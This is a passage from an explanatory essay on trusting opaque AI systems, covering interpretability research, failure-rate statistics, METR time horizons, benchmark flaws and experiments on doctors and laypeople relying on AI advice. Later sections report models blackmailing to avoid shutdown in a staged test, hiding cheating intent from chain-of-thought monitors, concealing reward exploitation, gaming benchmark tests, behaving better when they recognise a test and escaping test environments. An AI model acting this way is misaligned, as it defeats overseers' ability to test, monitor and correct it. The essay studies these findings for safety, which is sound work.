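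That "if" limits her argument. A bank can probably often find a readable model for car loans, and when it can, it has little excuse for using an opaque one. But nobody has found a short list of rules that can discuss a rash with a patient as well as a large language model can. Rudin's proposal is therefore no reason to reject the language model, though it is a reason for researchers to keep looking for a readable alternative.

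London also warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes. For example, one model for predicting hospital readmission associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk, but a doctor can't learn from that association how to prevent readmission.

Both sides appeal to a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

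London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual treatment, which was all it could learn from its data. Deciding who needs treatment is a different task, and nobody should use the network for it without testing it on that task. This describes the mistake fairly but doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed it. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the network's accuracy, because those hospitals gave the same extra care. The researchers noticed because another program, which learned rules from the same data, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk. A trial of the kind London wants would probably have revealed the problem too, if it had included enough people with asthma, but it would have been much more expensive than reading the rule, and some of those people might have died.

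### Cases unlike those in the record

The asthma case is an example of distribution shift. If the hospital had acted on the network's predictions, patients with asthma would have stopped receiving the care that made the predictions true.

A high average accuracy can hide this sort of danger. Suppose a program is wrong in 0.5% of ordinary cases and in every case of some rare kind, and the rare kind makes up 0.5% of the test. It would then get about 99% of the test right. If the rare kind grows to a fifth of the cases it handles after release, it will be wrong about 20% of the time, although the program itself has not changed.

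Rudin describes a case where researchers found such a weakness. A network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word was a useful clue at the hospitals that supplied the data. It could be useless or misleading at a hospital that labelled its images differently. Someone who knows the network relies on the word can predict this problem before it causes mistakes.

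The best argument for wanting an explanation as well as a record is that an explanation can cover cases the record doesn't. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load that no bridge has borne before, because she knows why bridges stand. But the explanation has to be correct and reasonably complete, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what a large language model does. A wrong theory can also make people overconfident about new cases, as it did with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. So this argument doesn't by itself favour a partial explanation over a long record.

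### When to defer

One view is that if a system has a good record but nobody can explain how it reaches its answers, a user should still defer to it completely and ignore her own opinion. Suppose a program answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of the questions, and the program will be right in about 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the doctor overrules the program whenever they disagree, her accuracy will be 80%, the same as without it.

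Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this goes too far. The doctor may know something the program doesn't, and an opaque program gives her no reasons to replace the ones she has given up. Human experts also tend to hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, whereas Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. He wants users to treat the output as strong evidence alongside their own. They should follow a system with a proven advantage by default, and withhold or reconsider their trust in any of four circumstances:

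- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception is hard to apply to an opaque system, because the user can't see what it considered. A confident doctor can almost always think of something the system might have missed. In the example above, she starts with only a 4 in 23 chance of being right when she disagrees, so her extra reason has to raise that chance above one half. Knowing that the scan belongs to another patient would clearly be enough, but a mere feeling that the patient looks well may not be.

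The first exception raises a different problem, because some systems have no clear area of use. A program that only looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina has one, but a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and its user gets no warning when she moves from a subject it has been tested on to one it hasn't. Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet his requirements, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging programs come close. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, makes the answer depend partly on the system's role. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

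### Handlers and commanders

Lange's user has to notice when a task is beyond a system's abilities. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people can learn to do this without understanding how the system works, much as a soldier learns to work with a dog. The soldier doesn't know how the dog's mind works, but he knows from long experience how it acts when nervous and which situations confuse it. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than transparency.

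He therefore wants the future users of an opaque military system, whom he calls handlers, to be present while its developers train it. They should know what data it learns from, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. They should stay with it in the field and during repairs. A handler would also be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle.

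Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. One dog's mistake affects one dog, but networked weapons that share software can all make the same mistake. He also says that a handler cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, where its record is least useful. The more basic difficulty is that a handler relies on signs from the dog, which stiffens, flattens its ears or refuses to move. If Lange is right that AI systems lack clear signs of failure, a handler could work with one for years and still not sense its next mistake. Wood points to pilots and tank commanders who can tell when something is wrong with their machines. But an engine often sounds different before it fails, and an image classifier may give no such warning.

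Researchers could test this by comparing how well experienced handlers and novices predict a system's errors. Wood's case rests on the analogy and on experience with simpler machines. Even if he is right about soldiers, his proposal would not help the woman with the rash, because she cannot attend her chatbot's training.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a trained user should by default make decisions herself. But they also argue that fatigue and overload can use up her capacity for good judgment. They imagine a commander who is coping with one threat and realises that a second would overwhelm her. She should first look for a subordinate who can help, or a simpler system whose behaviour people can predict. If there is none, she may let an opaque system do part of the work, such as shooting down incoming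 missiles, so that she can still think clearly about the rest. In their view, she has delegated more than she needed to if she ends the day with plenty of that capacity left.

Wood and Rebera consider two objections. The first is that some commanders lack the self-knowledge this requires, in which case their superiors should not let them make the choice. The second is that people who delegate a task may lose the skill to do it. Delegating only rarely should reduce this problem, but Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure remedy if people always delegate the same task first.

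Another problem is that the commander has to judge how tired she is when she is already tired. If she delegates only when she is close to her limit, she may have little attention left to supervise the system. Her exhaustion shows that she needs help, but not that the system would provide it. Wood and Rebera do, however, require her to expect an improvement and to have some idea of what mistakes the system might make and how serious they would be. She can hardly know this unless somebody has tested the system, so their argument, like Wood's, still depends on a track record.

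### How many trials a record needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

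$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Ten thousand trials without a failure are not enough, because a system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 37% chance of passing them all.

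Alice can also use the rule to work out how many clean boxes she would need to see to show that the chance of disaster is below her threshold. For a threshold of 1 in 3,000, she would need about 9,000. Capping Bob's losses raises the threshold to 1 in 300, so 900 would be enough. Limiting the harm an agent can do therefore also reduces the amount of testing it needs.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to automated cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, testers would have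 to record roughly 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers need far fewer miles to estimate the injury rate. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because automated cars may crash in different ways than human drivers do. Companies have since driven automated cars many millions of miles on public roads, so some of this evidence now exists.

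Engineers know enough about steel and loads to expect a new bridge to stand even before they test it. They therefore need less evidence from tests, and don't have to build 30,000 bridges to show that the next one will stand. The rule of three applies when the track record is the only evidence. A correct explanation can replace many trials, which is another reason to want one when failures are rare and disastrous.

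AI agents need very high reliability because they take many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of completing all 100, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time. Showing that even one kind of step is that reliable takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

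### Where the calculation breaks down

Real trials are often not independent. A tester might write 300 medical questions and reword each of them 100 times to get 30,000 trials. If a model gets every version of a question right whenever it gets one right, the tester effectively has only 300 trials, and a record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

An agent's success at one step can depend on what happened at earlier steps. One agent may book the wrong month at the first step and then get every later step wrong, while another notices its mistakes and corrects them. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, immediately repairing half of its errors raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 61%. If all the failures instead occur in 1 task out of 100, in which every step goes wrong, the agent still gets 99% of its steps right but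 completes 99% of its tasks. Success per step is therefore a poor guide to success on whole tasks, so it is better to test whole tasks.

Mistakes are also more harmful when they occur together. Doctors who each misdiagnose one patient in 1,000 will mostly make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch them, but copies of one program may all misdiagnose the same kind of patient, and asking another copy won't help.

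The trials also have to resemble the cases the system will face in use. A car's 275 million clean miles on dry roads are very little evidence of how it will drive in snow. A representative test is even harder to get if someone is trying to make the system fail. A fraudster tries different applications on a bank's program until one gets through, then sends it again, so the failure rate on ordinary applications is a poor guide to how much he can steal.

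A track record includes only the failures that someone recognises. If graders miss half of them, a clean record of 30,000 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000. A car crash is obvious, but a patient who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway may never find out that it was bad.

Finally, the calculation assumes that all the trials tested the same system. If developers change the model, strictly speaking the count starts again at zero. Repeating the trials may be only a nuisance when a program can grade 30,000 answers in a day, but nobody can repeat 275 million miles of driving after every update. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within months or even weeks, too soon for anyone to review the previous version fully. The old results still have some value, because a new version often behaves much like the last one. But to know how many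 of them still count, developers need to know what the update changed, and they can't find that out by reading the parameters. Doctors can draw on more than a century of results for aspirin because it is still the same molecule that Bayer first sold, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name.

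## What examination and testing of the systems have shown

A model's individual parameters reveal little, so researchers look for larger patterns in its internal activity, or they give it tasks and record the results. They have made progress with both approaches since 2025, but both still miss a lot.

### Finding a feature and checking it

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record all of them, but a single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A model seems to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, so it spreads each concept over many activations that it also uses for other concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can name.

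Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's internal activity while using only a few of its own units at a time. This restriction tends to give each unit a narrow job. Their second network has 30 million such units, which serve as the features.
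2. They label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.
3. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They drop the small contributions and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
4. They return to the original model, weaken or strengthen a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

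The last step is essential because the diagram describes the second network, which imitates the model imperfectly. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to the diagram, the model partly used a memorised shortcut, but the Dallas features also activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin.

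When the researchers weakened the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model named other state capitals. When they weakened the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen all the labels before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

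The swap shows that the Texas features influence the answer. Without such a check, a feature might only correlate with the answer, as a thermometer reading rises with a fever but doesn't affect it.

The same method showed that the model sometimes plans ahead. When it was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the rhyming line. Suppressing those features made the model less likely to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

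Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The one-quarter figure is their impression of how often the method worked, not the share of the model's behaviour they can explain, which would be much harder to define and measure.

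### Reading words that the model does not say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method that takes fewer resources and applied it mainly to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method is used to find activity that makes the model likely to say a particular word, either next or later.

Let $h_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activations at the last layer. A small change in $h_\ell$ produces some change in $h_{\text{final}}$, and calculus gives the rate of change for every pair of activations. The table of these rates is called a Jacobian matrix. It depends on the text the model is processing, so the researchers average it over a thousand texts and over the positions within them:

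$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The model already has a matrix, $W_U$, that turns the activations of the last layer into a score for every token it could produce. Leaving out a rescaling step, the researchers can therefore score the activations of a middle layer in the same way:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activity would tend to make the model output in an average context. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. J-space is their name for the part of the activity that a combination of a few such words can describe.

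One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 54%.

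Swapping the unstated animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number. The pattern for "spider" might instead contain a trace of "8", so that swapping the animal changed the answer directly, but then both swaps should work at the same layers.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the lens explains. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with about 6 to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, then tried to change its answer by swapping one part or the other. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's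 five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside it.

For other tasks, the J-space makes little difference. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, using information that the swap did not affect.

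Suppressing the strongest contents of the J-space had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to almost zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things a model does without its J-space, but in the paper the score on a set of trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

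The researchers also studied how models talk about experience, which is relevant to companion use. When they suppressed part of the J-space, the models used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own processing and the feelings of a person opening a letter from someone who had been silent for years. The J-space therefore contributes to emotional language about people as well as about the models themselves. If a chatbot tells the widower that it enjoys their talks, this result is not evidence either way about whether it does. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

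### Looking for hidden problems

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, which would reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power before a developer released a model. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that extremely capable systems might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

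Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of this model's replies, but almost never in a comparison model. The other had learned to exploit biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the prompt was unrelated to those biases, and never appeared in the comparison model's. The models' visible replies to such prompts did not reveal the problem.

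These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model. They could choose which words to count, and they had a similar model without the flaw for comparison. An auditor examining a new model usually has neither advantage. She would see long lists of words, many of them harmless, and have to decide which ones mattered. Even suspicious words can have a harmless explanation, since a model writing a crime novel presumably also has "fraud" and "secretly" in its J-space.

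A further experiment came closer to explaining why a model's behaviour had changed. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. They tested it without interrupting. In one test, it had to report on the work of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and made one up. Graders scored the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed patterns for words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the model without this training made no difference. On another test of deception, the same procedure reversed only part of the improvement.

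*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains comments that Anthropic requested from outside experts. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a publicly downloadable model from another developer. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses in audits, but also expects many false positives. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, which he says basically no existing interpretability method does.

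Some of the reasons are specific to this lens. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) appears as two separate words. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how the model relates them. It finds little that is interpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. A more general worry, which Gurnee and colleagues accept, is that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space. The model continued the Spanish passage without using it.

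In the autumn of 2026, researchers can follow some chains of reasoning and find some planted problems. That is far more than they could do a few years ago, but they are still far from reliably detecting most problems, and 2027 is close. This progress also does little so far for the woman with the rash, who would need to know whether the chatbot's advice came from a sound medical inference. A method that works on a quarter of prompts can't be relied on to show that.

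### Time horizons and the success rate behind them

Most of what people know about language models comes from tests of their behaviour. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most widely quoted measurements, the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

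The length is the time a person would take to do the task. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in ten minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours on whatever task it is given.

The choice of success rate matters enormously. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The curve has the form

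$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ controls how steeply success falls. The two published values imply that $k$ is about 0.58. With that value, the model would complete about 43% of tasks that take a person eight hours, so the fall after the horizon is gentle. The fall before it is gentle too, which is the bad news for anyone who needs reliability. The 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes, and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds.

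The last figure is only illustrative, because it extends the curve far beyond what METR's tasks can establish, and a few badly written tasks could account for much of it. Still, it shows why a 50% horizon is of little help in deciding what to delegate. A programmer who checks the result and can run the model again may be happy with a tool that succeeds half the time, but a traveller whose agent buys non-refundable tickets would want a success rate above 80%.

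METR's more recent values are much higher. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision of the tasks, raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose original estimate had a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. The rapid growth is much better established than any recent value, because GPT-4's horizon was so short that the increase would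 still be very large if the latest figures were off by a factor of three.

METR measured this growth mostly on tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program can score. Planning a widow's finances has neither, and people may disagree for years about whether the plan was good.

### Flaws in the tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard programming benchmark, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A program checks each solution by running tests on it.

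In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in this set that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions to at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

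Tests that reject correct answers make models look worse than they are, while problems seen in training make them look better. The size of each effect may differ from model to model, so nobody can work out a model's true score by subtracting one from the other. The audit concentrated on problems that models failed, so it was bound to find tests that were too strict and could easily have missed ones that were too lenient.

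A benchmark can remain in use for a long time before anyone notices how much of it is wrong. Models make this worse when they find loopholes, such as by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models finding such loopholes has become more common.

### Models that recognise a test

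People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and an examiner can usually allow for this. Language models can also tell tests from ordinary use, and have become better at it.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they serve. The training greatly reduced covert behaviour in tests. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test itself made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

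Gurnee and colleagues tested whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They gave Sonnet 4.5 six versions of a staged situation in which it could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown, and ran each version 30 times. In 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

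By the rule of three, 180 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1.7%. With the recognition suppressed, the rate was 7%. The calculation was correct, but the runs did not represent situations that the model takes to be real. (They weren't fully independent either, since there were only six versions.)

Suppressing internal patterns is artificial and may have had side effects, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would blackmail 7% of people in real situations of this kind. In 93% of the altered runs the model still did not attempt blackmail, and it usually gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But a developer who had seen only the first 180 runs would have had no sign that the model would attempt blackmail in 13 of the altered ones.

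More realistic tests would help, but testers would have to keep improving them if a model can tell a slightly artificial situation from a real one. Testers can also watch a model in actual use, but by then it can do real harm.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before they answer. This is an obvious place to look for the reasons for a model's answer. A supervisor can read it without understanding the mathematics inside the model, and a second AI system can read far more of it than a person could.

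Models use some of this text to work out their answers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the model got much worse at mathematical word problems if it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell much less if it could write out the steps. The researchers think the model was writing down intermediate results that it would otherwise have kept in its J-space. If so, a supervisor who reads the steps is reading part of the calculation.

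But a model can give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Dehaene and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lindsey's group about addition. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the size of the sum and separately worked out the last digit. The school method is common in the training text, so the model could describe it without having used it. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, and such explanations are easier to get wrong than reasoning written beforehand.

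The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be incomplete too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave this intention out of its reasoning and often continued to cheat. A developer who uses the chain of thought both to train a model and to check it could therefore destroy the evidence the check relies on.

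Written reasoning is thus better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. A supervisor has good reason to stop an agent that writes that it plans to skip a safety check, but she learns much less if it writes nothing suspicious. Examining the model's internal activity as well as its text can help. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received results that the auditor had made up. It ignored them in its reply and reported other invented news instead. The reply didn't indicate that it had noticed anything wrong, but the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" while the model was processing the results.

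### What tests can establish, and the gaps that remain

Despite these limits, a well-made test can settle some questions. If a model solves a problem that it could not have seen in training, we can conclude that it is able to solve problems of that kind at least sometimes, even if we do not understand how it works. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the same model might succeed with better instructions or more time. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

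Tests can also give a useful failure rate when the task is narrow and the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) distinguishes single-task systems from general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and finds measurable benefits from single-task systems when the task is well defined and suitable data exist. A bank can test its loan program on thousands of past applications, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot.

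A general-purpose system's good results on difficult tasks are a poor guide to how it will do on easier ones. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Because we can safely assume that a person who passes a hard mathematics exam can count, it is easy to assume the same of a model.

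Bengio and colleagues conclude that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a developer could release a system without discovering that it has a dangerous ability. The UN panel calls evaluation methods underdeveloped. It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

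Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first. The dilemma is less severe for measures that a government can easily reverse, and for those that produce evidence themselves, such as requiring developers to report failures.

The agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and several other experts contributed to both. The reports also summarise existing research, so any gap in it will appear in both. Their agreement is good evidence of what many specialists think, including those nominated by some thirty governments and international bodies to advise on the first report.

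Outsiders often cannot check the research either. The UN panel says that institutions for independently assessing AI systems are embryonic and that most countries lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in Science, that the most important findings about these models are also the hardest to verify. Developers hold most of the test results for unreleased models. Several developers have disclosed that models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, incidents that nobody outside could have discovered or reproduced.

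The same is true of much of the interpretability research. Anthropic's researchers studied the company's own models, using activations that it does not make public. Nanda could repeat the core experiments on Qwen because he could download its parameters, but he could not have repeated them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that people use.

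## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

If nobody outside a company can check its AI system, an obvious safeguard is to have the system advise and let a person decide. A doctor who reads a program's diagnosis before acting on it might catch its mistakes without knowing how the program works. How well this safeguard works depends on whether she rejects bad advice and follows good advice, which researchers can test.

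The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Following wrong advice is not enough to show this bias, because a doctor who sensibly defers to a more accurate program will share some of its mistakes. Experimenters therefore either plant errors in the advice and see whether people notice, or record each person's answers before and after seeing the advice and count how many right and wrong answers people give up.

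### The answers that doctors changed

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer of CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before seeing CORA's answers to 82.6% after.

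The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done even better by copying it. Their final answers were right on 31 of the 92 occasions when CORA was wrong, but wrong on 67 of the 644 occasions when it was right.

On 219 occasions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right on 171 of these, so switching to its answer was usually the better choice. Doctors switched in 110 of the 171, and gave up a right answer of their own in 17 of the other 48. They did not follow CORA blindly overall, but the pattern changes when the cases are split by what the doctor thought of the citations.

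| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Gave up her own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones when a citation seemed to support CORA. When no citation seemed to support it, they resisted nearly all of its bad advice but also ignored two thirds of its good advice. The 65% is based on only 23 decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citation supported it, in which case the citation did not cause them to switch.

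### Questions that the model gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, the most discussed of that year, in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers planted errors by choosing questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time. The results therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, not how AI usually affects accuracy. Newer models that the researchers tried often got five of the six questions right.

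Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication that showed stored wrong answers to anyone who asked for advice, these rates were 44% and 3%. Across the later conditions that did not pay for accuracy, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

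Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The table gives the results of the third study, which reminded people of the payments at every question. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
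| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under that payment rule, an average participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, while someone who declined all six would lose nothing.

The model led some people to give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know." It also reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so some people must have dropped an answer they knew or could have guessed. This doesn't prove that they were irrational, because the researchers did not tell them that the model was poor at such questions, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to believe one about a film.

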